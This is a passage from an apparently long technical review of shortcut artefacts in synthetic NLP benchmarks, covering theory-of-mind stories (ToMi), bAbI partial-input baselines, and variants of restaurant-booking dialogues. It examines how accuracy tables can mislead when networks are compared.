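| Rules | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 36.5 |
| Memory network | 100.0 | 90.7 | 77.2 | 44.3 |
| Relation network | 100.0 | 94.4 | 86.0 | 57.4 |
| EntNet | 100.0 | 94.9 | 90.6 | 66.8 |

An average of 77% on ToMi is roughly what a network would get by ignoring beliefs. In *Textual Time Travel*, Arodi and Cheung (2021) corrected some wrong answers in ToMi and found that only 1,460 of the 5,994 questions in the new test set concern a false belief. A network that answered memory questions correctly, and otherwise always gave the object's real location, would get the other 76% right. It would have scored even higher with the original labels, which marked some false beliefs as true. It would also answer every question about a true-belief story correctly, and those are a third of the set, so even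 its joint accuracy would be well above zero.

The rules' poor score on ToMi shows that the old shortcut no longer works, but it doesn't rule out others. Le and colleagues say that a more elaborate set of rules could solve ToMi but would have to take the agents into account. The pseudo-code they published with the dataset still has some marked regularities. Every story contains exactly one move, so every answer is one of two containers. One of the two characters in the questions is always the person who moved the object, and that person always knows where it went. A network can answer the first-order question about the mover by matching a name, so only about half of the first-order questions are a real test.

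### What the EntNet's lead is worth

The three networks tied on ToM-easy. On ToM, the EntNet led the relation network by half a point, and on ToMi it led by 4.6 points in average accuracy and 9.4 in joint accuracy. The three networks ranked in the same order on ToM and ToMi, so in this case the artefact only narrowed the gaps between them.

The difference is clearest on first-order questions. Only two containers are possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and a network that scores far below that is consistently picking the wrong one.

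| | Correct when the belief is true (%) | Correct when the belief is false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 85.5 | 12.6 |
| Relation network | 96.4 | 10.4 |
| EntNet | 94.3 | 55.0 |

If wrong answers always named the other container, the EntNet named the object's new place for 94% of true beliefs and 45% of false ones, so its answers depended heavily on what the character knew. Its 55.0% accuracy on false beliefs is little better than a coin toss, but a coin toss would also score only 50% on true beliefs. The relation network named the new place for 96% of true beliefs and 90% of false ones. For the memory network the figures are 85% and 87%, so its answers had practically nothing to do with belief.

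Le and colleagues conclude that explicitly tracking the state of the world is a useful built-in bias for theory-of-mind tasks. Their results are suggestive, but Le and colleagues don't report the spread over training runs or describe tuning the networks equally. Arodi and Cheung reran the networks on corrected data and again found the EntNet best overall and best on false beliefs, though they published figures only for the EntNet. It scored 68% on first-order false beliefs and 89% on second-order ones. The original study reported 36.6% for the latter, so its second-order scores are best ignored.

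Arodi and Cheung then saved the EntNet's memory after every sentence and added a hand-written rule for which saved copy to consult. For a first-order question, the rule picks the moment when the character left for good, or the end of the story if the character stayed or came back. For a second-order question, it picks the earlier of the two characters' moments. Unlike the rules of Le and colleagues, this one depends on who left. Accuracy on first-order false beliefs rose from 68% to 94%. A version of their network without this step did about as well as the ordinary EntNet, so the gain came from choosing the moment. The EntNet evidently keeps a good record of where things are, which supports a claim that it tracks the world. The harder part was working out how much of that record Sally had seen, and the programmers supplied that reasoning.

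### Faults in the repaired benchmark

ToMi also had faults, including wrong labels on some second-order questions. In one story, Liam leaves the bedroom before Hunter moves a pineapple from the cupboard to the pantry. The official answer to where Liam thinks Hunter will look for it was the pantry, even though Liam did not see the move.

Many stories also don't make clear where the containers are. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, showed 20 people a story in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, after which Oliver, still in the yard, moves an object out of a basket. Whatever the object and new container are, ToMi's answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. When the object was a hat and the new container a box, 80% of the answers agreed. When they were an apple and a pantry, only 20% did, presumably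 because people expect a pantry to be in the kitchen, where Ethan is. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) adds that the lack of control conditions makes some results on ToMi hard to interpret.

The most damaging finding for comparisons between networks is that ToMi can itself be learned in a way that doesn't transfer. It has only six types of sentence and a finite list of orders for them. Sclar and colleagues trained two systems on it: Arodi and Cheung's modified EntNet and a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They corrected ToMi's labels and added sentences to make clear where the containers were. Then they wrote three sets of 100 stories with the same kinds of sentence in new arrangements.

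| | ToMi (%) | Two stories joined (%) | Three active characters (%) | Several moves, four containers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified EntNet | 92.3 | 49 | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-3, trained on ToMi | 98.5 | 51 | 68 | 32 |

A ranking on ToMi is a poor guide to the ranking on closely related test sets. GPT-3 was six points ahead of the modified EntNet on ToMi but 46 points behind on stories with several moves. This doesn't establish that the EntNet's design is better, since the two models differ in size, earlier training and built-in help. GPT-3 also stayed slightly ahead on the other two sets, and the modified EntNet lost 54 points on average when Sclar and colleagues reworded the sentences.

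### Language models on ToMi

Without training on the task, language models at first did badly. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), GPT-3 models peaked at 60% on ToMi's questions about mental states, against 90–100% on factual ones. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), Yi, Zhu and colleagues left ToMi out of their experiments because earlier work had found several older, templated benchmarks close to saturated once models reason step by step.

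Some models still make errors on the reworded version, ParaphrasedToMi, but in the opposite direction from the networks of 2019. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites results from an earlier study in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 scored near 100% on false beliefs, but as low as 28.5% on true ones. A model with this pattern tends to give the object's old location, as if every story were a Sally-Anne test, whereas the 2019 networks tended to give the real location whatever the character knew. Ambiguous stories may account for part of this pattern.

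De Haan and colleagues saw language models make a similar mistake. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 all got full marks on standard Sally-Anne stories. In one altered story, Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Adu should be able to see the flower when he returns. All the models failed both versions of this problem, and Claude called it a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning. De Haan and colleagues blame an inability to picture the scene, but matching the story to a familiar template would produce the same error.

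Yi and colleagues use hand-written rules to diagnose why models make errors on newer tests. A language model translates the story into a list of actions, a program with fixed rules executes them, and the model then answers from the resulting record. This raised GPT-4o's score from 61.4% to 88.3% on a test about household actions, where people score 82.5%, and from 41.8% to 88.8% on one with several characters, where people score 93.5%. They infer that errors on such tests come mainly from unreliable parsing and state tracking, not from weak reasoning about beliefs.

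However, their rules leave out much less than those of Le and colleagues. The program records which character has seen each object and heard each remark, which is most of what theory of mind requires in a Sally-Anne story. The gain therefore shows where GPT-4o goes wrong, but not that the tests can be passed by ignoring the characters.

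## Withholding the question or the passage

Writing rules like those of Le and colleagues requires reading the generator's templates and thinking of a way round them. A partial-input baseline is more mechanical and needs only the dataset. The researcher hides part of every item, trains a network on the rest and checks its score. Researchers had already used such baselines to show that networks can answer many questions about images without the image.

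### Scrambling one input and retraining

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the check to bAbI and four other reading benchmarks. They made two corrupted copies of each dataset. In the passage-only copy, each passage kept its answer but got a randomly assigned question. In the question-only copy, they randomised the passage, scattering the candidate answers among random words if the network had to pick its answer out of the passage. They then trained the same architecture on each copy and on the intact data. Because the architecture stays the same, a drop in score should come from the missing information, provided all three training runs went equally well.

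The passage-only version of a three-hop key-value memory network scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks.

How surprising that is depends on the number of possible answers. The table covers those 14 tasks. Its guessing column is approximate because it assumes equally likely answers and is based on the sample questions and typical world (four people, six places and three objects) described by Weston and colleagues.

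| Task | Possible answers | Guessing (%) | Question only (%) | Passage only (%) | Full input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One supporting fact | 6 places | 17 | 18 | 53 | 100 |
| 2. Two supporting facts | 6 places | 17 | 17 | 86 | 100 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | 6 places | 17 | 22 | 60 | 39 |
| 4. Two-argument relations | 6 places | 17 | 22 | 59 | 100 |
| 7. Counting | 4 numbers | 25 | 48 | 85 | 94 |
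| 8. Lists | 8 sets of objects | 13 | 34 | 79 | 97 |
| 9. Negation | yes, no | 50 | 64 | 63 | 99 |
| 11. Pronouns | 6 places | 17 | 17 | 71 | 94 |
| 12. Conjunctions | 6 places | 17 | 15 | 74 | 100 |
| 13. Pronouns for two people | 6 places | 17 | 18 | 94 | 94 |
| 14. Time expressions | 6 places | 17 | 18 | 50 | 96 |
| 15. Deduction | 4 animals | 25 | 34 | 64 | 100 |
| 18. Sizes | yes, no | 50 | 91 | 53 | 93 |
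| 20. Motives | places and motives | – | 70 | 100 | 100 |

The headline count is about right, but it includes some of the wrong tasks. Only 13 of these scores are strictly above 50%, since task 14 is at 50% after rounding. Two of the 13 are poor evidence that the passage gives away the answer. With 1,000 test questions, the 53% on task 18 is barely distinguishable from coin tossing. On task 9, the question-only and passage-only networks scored almost the same, as they would if both had only learned that one answer is more common. The 50% threshold also leaves out task 16, where the passage-only network scored 47% even though the answer is one of at least four colours.

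Even one in six is too low a baseline for a network that can read the passage. In task 1, the answer is always the current place of one of four people. A random guess among those places is right at least a quarter of the time, and at least half the time on the first question, which comes after only two statements. The average over a whole story is therefore at least 30%. The passage-only score of 53% is still higher, but the scores of 79% to 100% on tasks 2, 7, 8, 13 and 20 are much stronger evidence of an artefact.

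### What the networks may have found

Kaushik and Lipton don't identify the regularities behind these scores. On task 13, where each sentence describes two people moving at once, a plausible shortcut is to return the place in the last sentence, which works if most questions are about whoever has just moved. On task 20, a model may be able to infer both the question and the answer from the last sentence. In the sample story from Weston and colleagues, the last sentence is "Daniel is hungry" and the first question is where Daniel goes.

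Task 18 has the opposite problem, since the question-only network scored 91%. In the simulated world, a chocolate has a size of 0.5 and a box of chocolates has a size of 1, so the answer to whether the box fits in the chocolate is the same in every story. A person would also know the answer without reading the passage, but the task is meant to test whether a network can chain the size comparisons in the text.

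In earlier work on task 18, the LSTM of Weston and colleagues scored 52% with 1,000 training examples, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported that an LSTM scored 93% with 10,000. The higher score is only two points above what Kaushik and Lipton's network achieved without any facts about sizes, so the improvement may not mean that the LSTM learned to reason about sizes once it had enough data.

### When the full network is the weak one

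On task 3, the passage-only network beat the full one by 21 points. Poor training can explain this deficit, but the extra information cannot, because the full network could always ignore the question. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained several similar memory networks on this task and got 29% to 60% with 1,000 examples, but 82% to 98% with 10,000. Kaushik and Lipton don't state how many examples they used. They describe the passage-only network as matching the full one on task 3, which understates the full network's failure.

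They say the same of task 16, where the scores were 47% and 48%. Here too the full network had probably got stuck. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also got 48% in one version, but 98% when they began training without the step that turns match scores into weights and restored it later. The question evidently matters on task 16, at least to a network that has learned the task.

On task 13, the full and passage-only networks both scored 94%, whereas a well-trained memory network reaches nearly 100%. The full network may therefore have learned only the passage-only shortcut. A network relying on that shortcut would fall just one percentage point short of bAbI's 95% pass mark. Kaushik and Lipton report matching scores on four tasks, but only the task 20 result shows that a network can get full marks without the question.

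Kaushik and Lipton's score of 100% on task 4 also deserves some caution. They say that their network represented passages as unordered words, but Weston and colleagues designed the task so that a network that ignores word order would fail. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' version without word order scored 68% with both 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Perhaps Kaushik and Lipton's description of their network leaves something out.

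### Better matching or better passage classification

Researchers often credit a new reading network's gains to better matching between question and passage. Kaushik and Lipton argue that nobody can tell whether this is true without partial-input baselines, because the network may just be better at classifying passages without using the question. They want papers on new architectures to report scores with each input withheld as well as the full score. For example, if a new attention layer raised the full score from 80% to 90% and the passage-only score from 60% to 70%, better passage classification could explain the whole gain. If the passage-only score stayed at 60%, the case for better matching would be much stronger.

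Kaushik and Lipton ran only one architecture on bAbI, so their results don't show whether any published ranking had this fault, but a comparison with older LSTM results is suggestive. The LSTM of Weston and colleagues, which did receive the question, scored within three points of Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only network on ten of the 20 tasks. Five of those tasks have yes-or-no answers, or nearly so, and both networks did little better than guessing on them. Tasks 12 and 13 are stronger evidence, because the LSTM scored 74% and 94%, exactly the passage-only figures. It reached only 77% and 94% with ten times as much data, in the results that Sukhbaatar and colleagues give.

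If the LSTM was ignoring the question on task 13, its six-point deficit against a good memory network understates the difference between the two designs. Only the memory network would be using the question, but the artefact would have hidden this advantage because nearly all the items can be answered without the question.

However, two systems with equal scores may follow different rules. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word-based classifier at finding the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. The classifier saw only one step at a time. Each system was right on 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of those were failures that both got right. Comparing the LSTM's answers with the passage-only network's, item by item, would show whether they shared a shortcut.

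### Shortcuts that need both inputs

In the experiment, SQuAD was hard to answer from the question or the passage alone. QANet, a network that combines attention with convolutions, had an F1 of 79.1% on the intact data, against 14.8% with the passage alone and 4.0% with the question alone. The last figure was bound to be low, because a network that has to select words from a scrambled passage has little information to use. Kaushik and Lipton judged SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed".

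They also considered CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets they tested. Each question is a sentence summarising a news article, with a name removed. An attention network scored 77.8% with both the passage and the question, 38.3% with the passage alone and 25.6% with the question alone. An article mentions about 26 people, places and organisations on average, so guessing among them would score about 4%. Networks given only one input scored far above chance, and CNN looks good mainly because the network given both scored much higher still.

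That lead can come from simple word matching rather than deep understanding. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, built a classifier from a few hand-designed features, such as how often a name occurs and whether the words beside it also appear beside the blank. It scored 67.9%, more than any network in the study that introduced the dataset. Removing the feature for adjacent words lowered the score most. This kind of matching needs both the question and the passage, so a partial-input baseline cannot detect it. Such a baseline would also miss the theory-of-mind rules of Le and colleagues, which need both the question and the story.

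Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a network decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence. A in the first sentence and B in the second marked implication, A with F marked contradiction, and A with D marked neither. They arranged the other combinations so that every code word occurred equally often with all three labels. Either sentence alone then doesn't help predict the label, but a network that sees both can get every label right without understanding any English.

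Feng and colleagues also looked for shortcuts of this kind in the original SNLI data. A classifier given only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised the score to 74.6% and correctly classified 15% of the items that the original classifier had got wrong. They call the extra noun useless to a person. That seems too strong for one of their examples, where the noun is *camera* and the second sentence has a boy crying. People usually smile at cameras, so the word is some evidence of a contradiction. Still, a low partial-input score rules out only shortcuts that the network could have learned from the part of the input it was given.

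### Whether a network uses the shortcut

A high partial-input score proves that a shortcut exists, but a network given the full input might not use it. Xu and Gao tested this with 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's makers had inserted an error into each run, which also caused the agent's written reasoning to stop at the faulty step in all but one run. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore finds the faulty step 99.7% of the time, but GPT-4.1, given the whole run, scored 58.8%.

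To test which models relied on this cue, Xu and Gao wrote plausible reasoning into the later steps and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. They also trained two smaller models on the benchmark's labels, twice each. These scored 99.7% to 100% before the cue moved, far above GPT-4.1, but then lost 31 to 99 points. A word-based classifier with no information about where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points on the same altered runs, so the added text itself explains only a small part of the largest losses.

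The bAbI networks are more like the trained models in this experiment than like GPT-4.1, because they learn only from the benchmark's training set. A shortcut revealed by a partial-input baseline in bAbI is therefore a serious concern for those networks, and a smaller one for a language model that has never trained on the task.

### Partial inputs and language models

Researchers who test language models usually withhold the passage without retraining the model, which mostly measures what it already knows. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) introduces a synthetic benchmark built from biographies and reports that two models failed its questions when they could not see the text. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the answers, but it doesn't rule out artefacts that a model could learn by training on the templates, which Kaushik and Lipton's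 version tests for.

For questions about the real world, prior knowledge is a larger problem. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, separates 1,601 questions that models can answer without a source from 1,665 that depend on one. Every model setup scored 27 to 40 points higher on the first group. Some gap is unavoidable when the groups are chosen this way, but reporting their scores separately at least keeps recall of wine facts from being mistaken for reading comprehension. *Read As Human* (2026), which presents a method for compressing long texts, reports question-only scores beside its main results, much as Kaushik and Lipton had asked.

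Partial-input success may also involve some real skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer choices without the question. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing among four choices would give 25%. The models' written reasoning included shallow tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but also attempts to work out the missing question. When models attempted this on ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they got wrong. Balepur and colleagues conclude that partial-input success is not always a flaw, but they treat the written reasoning as soft evidence of what the models did and cannot rule out that some questions had leaked into training.

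Their argument supports the models more than it supports the tests. Reconstructing a question from its answers takes some knowledge of science, but if a model can do it, the item no longer checks whether the model can read the question. Some items are also easy to repair. In one, the question was what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

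## Changing the wording of synthetic restaurant dialogues

Researchers can test whether a network needs part of an item by withholding that part. They can also keep all the content, reword it in a way that would hardly trouble a person, and check whether the network's score drops. Several groups have done this with synthetic conversations about booking a restaurant table.

### The Dialog bAbI tasks

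*Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) extended the bAbI approach from single questions to whole conversations. Its simulator uses a database that lists each restaurant's cuisine, location, price range, party size, rating, phone number and address. In task 1, a bot asks for any of four preferences the user has left out (cuisine, location, party size and price), then queries the database. In task 2, the user changes some preferences and the bot has to revise the query. In task 3, the bot suggests restaurants, highest rating first, until the user accepts one. In task 4, it supplies a phone number, an address or both. Task 5 combines the first four tasks. Task 6 instead uses real conversations between people and booking systems, taken from a 2014 research competition.

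In tasks 1 to 5, the network chooses each of the bot's turns by ranking 4,212 candidate sentences and queries, and a turn counts as correct only if the right candidate comes first. The simulator has 43 sentence patterns for the user and 20 for the bot, and the bot has only one way of saying each thing. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) finds "minimal surface variation" even in the full dialogues of task 5.

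Per-response accuracy is the share of bot turns that are right, and per-dialogue accuracy is the share of dialogues in which every bot turn is right. In one task 1 dialogue, the bot's seven turns are a greeting, an acknowledgement, questions about cuisine, party size and price, a promise to look for options, and a query for Indian food in Paris for six at a moderate price. A bot whose only mistake is to put *London* in the query instead of *Paris* scores 86% per response and 0% per dialogue.

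| Task | Rules, per response (%) | Rules, per dialogue (%) | Memory network, per response (%) | Memory network, per dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Querying the database | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| 2. Revising the query | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3. Suggesting restaurants | 100 | 100 | 74.9 | 2.0 |
| 4. Giving phone numbers and addresses | 100 | 100 | 59.5 | 3.0 |
| 5. Full dialogues | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 49.4 |
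| 6. Real conversations | 33.3 | 0 | 41.1 | 0 |

The hand-written rules score perfectly because the simulator is completely predictable. Bordes and colleagues wanted to know what a network could learn from 1,000 example dialogues. They found that their learned methods ranked in much the same order on real conversations as on synthetic ones, and took this as support for using synthetic data as a stand-in. But the rules and the memory network changed places on task 6, so synthetic data is a better stand-in for comparing learned methods with each other than for comparing them with rules.

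### Turns that are the same for every user

A model can earn most of its per-response score on turns that don't depend on what the user wants. Eshghi, Shalyminov and Lemon (2017), in *Bootstrapping incremental dialogue systems from minimal data*, trained a memory network on five task 1 dialogues. It chose 72.6% of bot turns correctly but got almost none of the database queries right. The bot's turns before the query are highly predictable and are the same whether the user wants French or Thai food.

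Task 4 shows how routine turns can inflate a network's score. *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, 2019) gives an average of 3.5 bot turns per dialogue in this task. A quarter of the users ask for a phone number, a quarter for an address and half for both, so an average of 1.5 turns supply information and the other 2 are routine. A bot that got every routine turn right and every phone number and address wrong would score 2/3.5, or 57.1%. The memory network scored 59.5%, only 2.4 points higher. Bordes and colleagues tested a simpler model that received only the user's latest utterance, which makes it in effect a partial-input baseline. It scored 57.2%, which suggests that the memory network gained almost nothing from its memory on this task.

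Per-dialogue accuracy has the opposite fault of magnifying small differences. If a bot gets each turn right with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole dialogue of *n* turns right with probability *a*ⁿ. Task 5 averages 18 bot turns, so for the memory network, which gets 96.1% of turns right, the formula gives 0.961¹⁸, or 49%, almost exactly its per-dialogue score. At 99% per turn, the formula gives 83%. A large gap between two networks in per-dialogue accuracy may therefore come from a gap of a few points per turn.

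In task 1, measuring accuracy on the database query alone avoids both problems. The query contains all four of the user's preferences, so the bot must have understood the user to get it right, and each dialogue has only one query.

### Hesitations, restarts and corrections

In *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017) built bAbI+ by adding three features of ordinary speech to the user's turns in task 1: hesitations ("we will be uhm eight"), restarts, where the user breaks off and begins the sentence again, and corrections, where the user replaces one preference with another ("with french oh no spanish food"). About 40% of user turns have a hesitation, 5% a restart and 21% a correction. The corrections are no more frequent than in real speech, where earlier work had found them in 20% of turns in one collection of conversations and 40% in another.

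The memory network's figures in the table come from Shalyminov and colleagues. The other figures come from *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models* (Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández, 2018), which repeated the experiment with a recurrent network that generates its reply word by word and can attend to any earlier word.

| Training dialogues | Test dialogues | Memory network, queries correct (%) | Recurrent network with attention, queries correct (%) |
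|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 100 | 100 |
| Original | bAbI+ | 28 | 50.4 |
| bAbI+ | bAbI+ | 53 | 98.7 |
| bAbI+ | Original | 99 | 99.2 |

The original task 1 has an artefact that explains the drop to 28%. Each user mentions only one cuisine, one city, one party size and one price range, so a bot can fill in the query by copying any word of the right type. This rule fails when users correct themselves, because the dialogue then contains two values of the same type. An average dialogue has five user turns, so roughly 0.79⁵, or 31%, of the bAbI+ dialogues should contain no correction. A network that coped with hesitations and restarts but got every corrected dialogue wrong would score about 31%. Hupkes and colleagues found that their own network, trained on the original dialogues, handled hesitations and restarts almost perfectly but seemed to choose at random between the two values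 in a correction.

This failure is weak evidence against the memory network's design, because no network could have learned what "sorry" means here from the original training data. Shalyminov and colleagues predicted the drop for that reason.

The 53% accuracy after training on bAbI+ is more informative. Shalyminov and colleagues generated more training dialogues by adding random disfluencies to the same originals. Accuracy rose to 65.8% with 10,000 dialogues and 80.5% with 100,000, so they concluded that the network can learn to handle disfluencies but needs an impractical amount of data. But the network also made many errors on its own training set. With 1,000 dialogues, it got 72% of the queries right on the training set and 53% on the test set. With 100,000, it got 83.3% and 80.5%. More data nearly closed the gap between training and testing, but the network still could not fit its training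 dialogues. This suggests a limit in how it represents sentences or in how well the training worked.

The result from Hupkes and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since their recurrent network needed only 1,000 bAbI+ dialogues to reach 98.7%. It could attend to single words, whereas a memory network compresses each utterance into one vector. In the version that Bordes and colleagues describe, that vector ignores word order, so a change from French to Spanish looks the same as a change from Spanish to French. Shalyminov and colleagues report that their memory network preserved word order, though perhaps not well enough. The recurrent network needed attention, and got only 0.2% of the queries right without it.

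bAbI+ could have an artefact of its own, because every correction and restart comes with a phrase such as "oh no" or "sorry". In one collection of real telephone conversations, fewer than a fifth of corrections do. When Hupkes and colleagues removed these phrases from the test dialogues, accuracy fell only from 100% to 97%, and they concluded that the network did not need them. However, these figures average over all the bot's turns. With about seven turns per dialogue, a 3% error rate would be compatible with wrong queries in about a fifth of the dialogues, if all the errors were there.

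### A parser with full marks

Shalyminov and colleagues compared the memory network with DyLan, a parser that applies a grammar to the dialogue word by word and builds a formal description of its meaning. When a speaker makes a correction, DyLan backtracks to an earlier point in its analysis and continues from there. It scored 100% on both the original dialogues and bAbI+, which the researchers took as evidence that linguistically informed models generalise well.

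The parser started with a large advantage, because one of the researchers had extended its grammar by hand to cover the wording of bAbI, and the grammar already handled corrections and restarts. The same team then chose the disfluencies for bAbI+. A reviewer objected that the result was trivial because the parser was a carefully tuned rule-based system. The researchers replied that they had added no rules for disfluencies, since the ability to handle them "comes for free" with a general grammar.

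They have a point, because the parser handled sentences that nobody had specifically prepared it for, and the memory network did not. But the parser's success shows what building in the right knowledge can achieve, and is poor evidence of how well the two designs learn, especially as rules had already solved the original task. The scoring also differed, since the memory network had to pick out the correct query, while the parser's description of the dialogue only had to contain the right preferences and no wrong ones.

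The advantage mostly disappeared when Eshghi and colleagues scored a full dialogue system built on this grammar by the same measure as the memory network. After training on five original dialogues, their system chose 74.1% of bot turns correctly on the original dialogues and 65.2% on bAbI+. The memory network scored 72.6% and 73.2%. Eshghi and colleagues present their system's scores as main results, although they also warn that this measure can mislead. A fairer comparison would use wording changes chosen by people with no stake in either system.

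### Preprocessing that looks like architecture

The memory network failed task 4 because it represented phone numbers as vectors that were too similar to tell apart. Bordes and colleagues fixed this with "match features", seven extra marker words, one for each type of database entry. If a candidate reply contains a phone number that also occurs in the conversation, a program adds the phone marker to the reply. The network then only has to learn that a request for a phone number should be answered with a reply that has that marker.

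Wu went further and replaced the values with placeholders. A program turns "Book a table in Madrid for two" into "Book a table in [LOC-1] for [NUM-1]" and records what each placeholder stands for. The network chooses a reply containing placeholders, and the program puts the real values back. The network no longer has to distinguish thousands of phone numbers and addresses, and a city that never occurred in training looks the same to it as a familiar one.

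The table includes two variants of the memory network. The gated memory network (Liu and Perez, 2016, *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks*) learns how much retrieved information to let in at each hop. Wu's dynamic query memory network adds a recurrent network between hops to track the order of events.

| Network | Preprocessing | Task 4, per response (%) | Task 5, per response (%) | Task 5, per dialogue (%) |
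|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | none | 59.5 | 96.1 | 49.4 |
| Gated memory network | none | 57.2 | 96.3 | 52.5 |
| EntNet | none | 57.2 | 97.3 | 46.3 |
| Dynamic query memory network | none | 57.2 | 99.2 | 88.7 |
| Memory network | match features | 100 | 93.4 | 19.7 |
| Gated memory network | match features | 100 | 98.0 | 72.5 |
| EntNet | placeholders | 100 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| Dynamic query memory network | placeholders | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 |

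On task 4, the architecture made no useful difference. All four networks scored near the 57% available for routine turns, and 100% once a program helped with the values. Anyone who compared a plain memory network with an EntNet that used placeholders would see a gain of about 40 points and might well credit the entity slots instead of the placeholders.

Liu and Perez come close to this mistake on task 5. They describe a "breakthrough" in per-dialogue accuracy, from less than 20% to over 70%. Both figures are for networks with match features, which made the ordinary memory network much worse on this task. Without them, the ordinary network scored 49.4% and the gated network was only three points ahead. Liu and Perez also took their baseline figures from Bordes and colleagues. Rajendran, Ganhotra and colleagues trained their own ordinary memory network for *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented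 Dialog with Multiple Answers* (2018). It scored 77.1% without match features and 81.5% with them, better than the gated network in either condition. The gated network may therefore have scored higher because the baseline was poorly tuned.

Wu reports results for each network with and without placeholders, so the effect of the placeholders can be separated from that of the network. Placeholders raised the dynamic query network's per-response accuracy only slightly, from 99.2% to 99.9%, and its per-dialogue accuracy by about 10 points. They mattered far more on test dialogues with cities and cuisines that were absent from training, where the same network's per-dialogue accuracy rose from 0% to 91.6%.

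Preprocessing can also reveal a difference between architectures. On task 3, all four networks scored 74.9% per response without placeholders, presumably because they all handled the routine turns but failed to sort restaurants by rating. With placeholders, the dynamic query network got 90.8% of whole dialogues right and the EntNet 40.3%. Wu's networks had the same preprocessing here, so this gap is better evidence about their designs than the earlier tie. It is less obvious, though, why placeholders should help a network sort.

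### Letting the bot ask in any order

The original simulator also allows only one correct next turn at each point, because the bot always asks for missing preferences in the same order (cuisine, location, party size, price) and no two restaurants it can suggest have the same rating. In their permuted version of task 5, Rajendran and colleagues let the bot ask its questions in any order, allowed restaurants to have equal ratings, and counted any valid next turn as correct.

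With match features, the ordinary memory network's per-dialogue accuracy fell from 81.5% on the original task to 30.3% on the permuted one, while its per-response accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 93.3%. If errors were independent, those per-response accuracies would give per-dialogue accuracies of 80% and 29% over 18 turns, so the compounding of errors across turns accounts for nearly all of the drop in per-dialogue accuracy.

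The amount of training data also affected accuracy. Rajendran and colleagues sampled 1,000 training dialogues from about 11,000 to match the size of the original set. When they trained and tested on the full sets, the network got 63.9% of dialogues right. Some of the fall to 30.3% therefore came from having few examples of each order, and that part is not evidence that the network had relied on the fixed script as a shortcut. Because they retrained the network on permuted dialogues, their experiment measures how much easier the script made the task to learn.

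Rajendran and colleagues also proposed a new network, which learns to mask part of its internal state before choosing a reply. Two training dialogues may be identical up to some point and then continue with different, equally valid questions. Training on one makes the network less likely to choose the other, and the mask is meant to limit this effect. Per-dialogue accuracy rose from 30.3% to 47.3%. But the masked network also had a second phase of training by trial and error, and they do not report giving the ordinary network the same phase. Without match features, the masked network scored 32% and the ordinary one 22%. Removing a term that encourages exploration in the second phase lowered the masked network's score to 24.6%, so most of its lead depended on that term.

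### A ranking that reversed

In *Effects of Naturalistic Variation in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Ganhotra, Moore and colleagues (2020) added whole turns to the task 5 test dialogues, taken from a catalogue of patterns in natural conversation. For example, a user might ask what else the bot can do or complain that it has misunderstood. The additions don't change what the user wants, and the researchers scored only the bot turns already in the original test.

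They compared two networks that can copy words from the conversation into a reply. GLMP, which Wu's thesis also describes, sketches a reply and then copies in the details. BossNet, from *Disentangling Language and Knowledge in Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2018), is designed to keep what it learns about language separate from the facts in the database.

| Network | Original, per response (%) | Original, per dialogue (%) | With added turns, per response (%) | With added turns, per dialogue (%) |
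|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLMP | 99.2 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 12.7 |
| BossNet | 97.8 | 67.2 | 90.4 | 37.9 |

GLMP led by 21 points in per-dialogue accuracy on the original test and trailed by 25 on the altered one. The order also reversed in per-response accuracy, so the reversal is not just an effect of errors compounding over a dialogue. GLMP's lead evidently depended on the test dialogues following the same routine as the training dialogues.

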